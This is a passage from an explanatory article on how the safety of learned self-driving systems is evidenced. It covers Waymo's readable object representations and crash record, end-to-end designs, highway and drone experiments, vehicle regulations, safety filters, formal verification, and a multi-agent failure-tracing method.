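
A clean record was therefore the likelier result even with the fault present.

### Readable objects beside unreadable numbers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its driving model pass each other unlabelled embeddings, and the model also produces readable, structured representations of objects, their attributes and the road layout. If these structured representations were a concept layer, the embeddings would be a very large residual.

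Waymo lists three uses for the structured part: checking safety while the car drives, running realistic simulations efficiently, and giving clear feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning. It does not list explaining decisions to passengers or supervisors. A separate validation layer in the car also checks each path the learned model generates. For this check, the objects must be accurate, but they need not be the reason the model chose the path. However, if the check gets its objects from the same sensor network as the planner, both could miss a pedestrian whom that network fails to detect.

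A slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, has a diagram in which a language model sends "rationales", among other outputs, to the component that generates driving actions. The diagram cannot show whether changing a rationale would change the vehicle's path, and experiments on other driving models found that the effect can be weak.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favour end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end network after finding it very difficult to write human values into rules. The article also argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo, whose research model EMMA produces planned paths, objects and road features directly from camera data. So an end-to-end network can also have readable outputs.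 Engineers still need to know whether those outputs affect the path, or whether another program uses them to check it.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has tried such systems, so its opinion is some evidence, but the article gives no crash rates for those systems. Axios also notes that stricter standards would favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

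### What Waymo's crash record can support

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance, adjusted for where the cars drove. The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
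|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, lateral crash between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| Injury, front-to-rear crash between vehicles | 169 | 88 |

This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true average was about nine serious crashes over this distance, that would still be far below 58. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crashes it must report to the government and published their identification numbers so others can check the work. Human drivers fail to report some crashes, and Waymo did not adjust the serious-injury figure for this, so its advantage is probably larger than it looks.

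The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, so it is not evidence about car A's merge from a highway ramp. It also combines miles driven with different versions of the software, while a safety case has to cover the version about to be deployed. Waymo treats the crash figures as a check after deployment and uses its safety case to judge readiness. In a September post, Waymo (2026) cites a formal review before deployment and a paper with its acceptance criteria.

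The record also cannot show how much the structured representations contribute, because Waymo's cars have lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate validation layer as well. To isolate the effect of the readable representations, engineers would have to remove them, leave everything else the same and compare the results in simulation.

### A hundred cars on a real highway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium ran 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. This is the closest road experiment to a test of a large learned team, but its reinforcement-learning policy was trained with a single agent and then copied to many cars. The experiment therefore tested how learned vehicles drive near each other without having trained together.

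The safeguards did not depend on anyone reading the policy. A human driver steered each car, and the policy adjusted the settings of the factory adaptive cruise control, which still controlled the distance to the vehicle ahead. A bad output could result in an unsuitable speed, but the cruise control limited the consequences. A merging policy is harder to contain this way because it also controls when the car enters another lane, and stopping at the end of a ramp can also be dangerous.

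Geles and colleagues raced real drones using jointly trained policies. When four drones ran copies of the same policy, average completion was about 90 per cent in simulation and 91 per cent in real flights. This match supports using simulation for that system, although the real-flight figure comes from only three races on one track, with a motion-capture system supplying exact positions.

### Do the rules require readable policies?

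The main rules and standards call for evidence that a vehicle is safe and generally leave the design of its software to the company. UL 4600 takes this approach, as does ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 international specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which calls for an argument supported by evidence. A developer could cite a concept layer as part of that evidence, but could also use test results and independent checks. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in January 2026, combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring of vehicles in use.

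The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring readability. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to be designed so that people can oversee them. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply these duties directly to AI that falls under EU vehicle-approval law, and only requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Even where the duties apply directly, they concern interpreting outputs and supervising use, so a developer could meet them without labeling every internal variable.

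Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard applies to driving, so a readable policy that drives badly would fail it. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and some states also require permits for automated driving. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised federal guidance for giving no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and recommended making safety self-assessments mandatory. Federal regulators have since relied heavily on crash reports and recalls. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened its investigation of Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. Regulators can use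 these tools to make a company repair a fault, but usually only after it has appeared on the road.

None of these texts requires an automated vehicle to have a readable policy before it goes on the road. A concept layer may help a company explain a crash to a regulator, but the company still needs the same evidence of safe driving as one without a concept layer.

### Filters, proofs and simulators

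A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. For car A, the rule could require enough room for car B to stop behind it, even if A brakes hard just after merging. If both cars can brake at b, and B takes time t to react, the smallest safe gap is

B's speed × t + (B's speed² − A's speed²) / 2b

If B travels at 30 metres per second and A at 25, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 53 metres. The filter needs only speeds and distances, so it would work with an unreadable policy.

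A may never find a gap that the filter accepts. If 1,800 cars an hour pass at 30 metres per second, the front of one car is on average only 60 metres from the front of the next. Human drivers can merge into such traffic because somebody makes room. Designers could let the filter accept a shorter gap when "B will yield" is high, but the filter would then depend on the estimate it was supposed to guard against.

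Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a rule holds in every case a model covers. Concepts can make this easier by giving the last stage only a few inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that car A, using the scoring formula from the first merging example, never accelerates when "gap long enough" is 0. With two seconds of ramp left and "B will yield" at 0.9, the score is

4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0.6

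This is positive, so the car accelerates into a gap that is too short. An engineer can find this dangerous fault with simple algebra, without a test drive.

The engineer could add a rule that blocks acceleration whenever "gap long enough" is 0, and the proof would then cover every combination of concept values, but not errors in estimating the gap. A residual would make the proof much harder, because the proof would also have to hold for every possible value of the residual's unlabelled numbers.

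Simulation lets engineers repeat rare events that would take years to encounter on the road. Cruise used simulation and past driving data to estimate how often its collision fault might recur, but the top of its estimated range was ten times the bottom. Waymo builds its simulator, its driving model and the "critic" that evaluates the driving from the same underlying model. This makes it easier to improve them together, but a mistake in the shared model might affect all three. Tests built by outsiders and records from real roads help guard against that.

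### Finding the first agent to fail

Engineers can also trace a failure through a team without using concepts. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to identify the agent that failed first, which is difficult because a teammate may show the effects before that agent does.

Their method first looks for agents whose policies have become unusually sensitive to small changes in what they observe. Let J(o) be the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to its preferred action under observation o. For a small change η, the method calculates

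remainder = J(o + η) − [J(o) + slope × η]

The part in square brackets is what J would be if it changed in a straight line. Suppose this estimate has J rising from 0.1 to 0.3 when car B's position shifts by one metre, but J actually rises to 0.9. The remainder is 0.6. If the remainder normally stays below 0.1, the method flags the agent.

The second step works backwards from the first agent flagged. It uses a critic to calculate how strongly each teammate's action affects that agent and whether the effect grows more than proportionally. It then follows the strongest growing influence back towards its source.

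Shefin and colleagues tested this by forcing one agent to take its worst action in a navigation game and a StarCraft battle. The first step alone identified that agent in 84.0 to 99.1 per cent of episodes, depending on the game and training method. Adding the second step raised the range to 88.2 to 99.4 per cent. Guessing would be right a third of the time with three agents and a fifth of the time with five.

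The evidence about how failures spread is weaker. The researchers attacked the same agent once when the method predicted a strong effect on a teammate and once when it predicted a weak one. The effect lasted longer in the predicted strong case in 71 to 82 per cent of comparisons in the navigation game, but in only 55 and 60 per cent in StarCraft, where chance would give 50. The method also assumes that each failure starts with one agent, and the attacks force that agent to take its worst actions, which may be easier to detect than an ordinary mistake.

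In the merging example, this method could identify car B as the source of a failure, but not show that B had mistaken a queue for a yielding car. A concept layer could supply that detail if its estimates affected B's actions. When two cars stay side by side because each responds correctly to the other, no car fails first, so neither the method nor the concept layer would identify one as the source.
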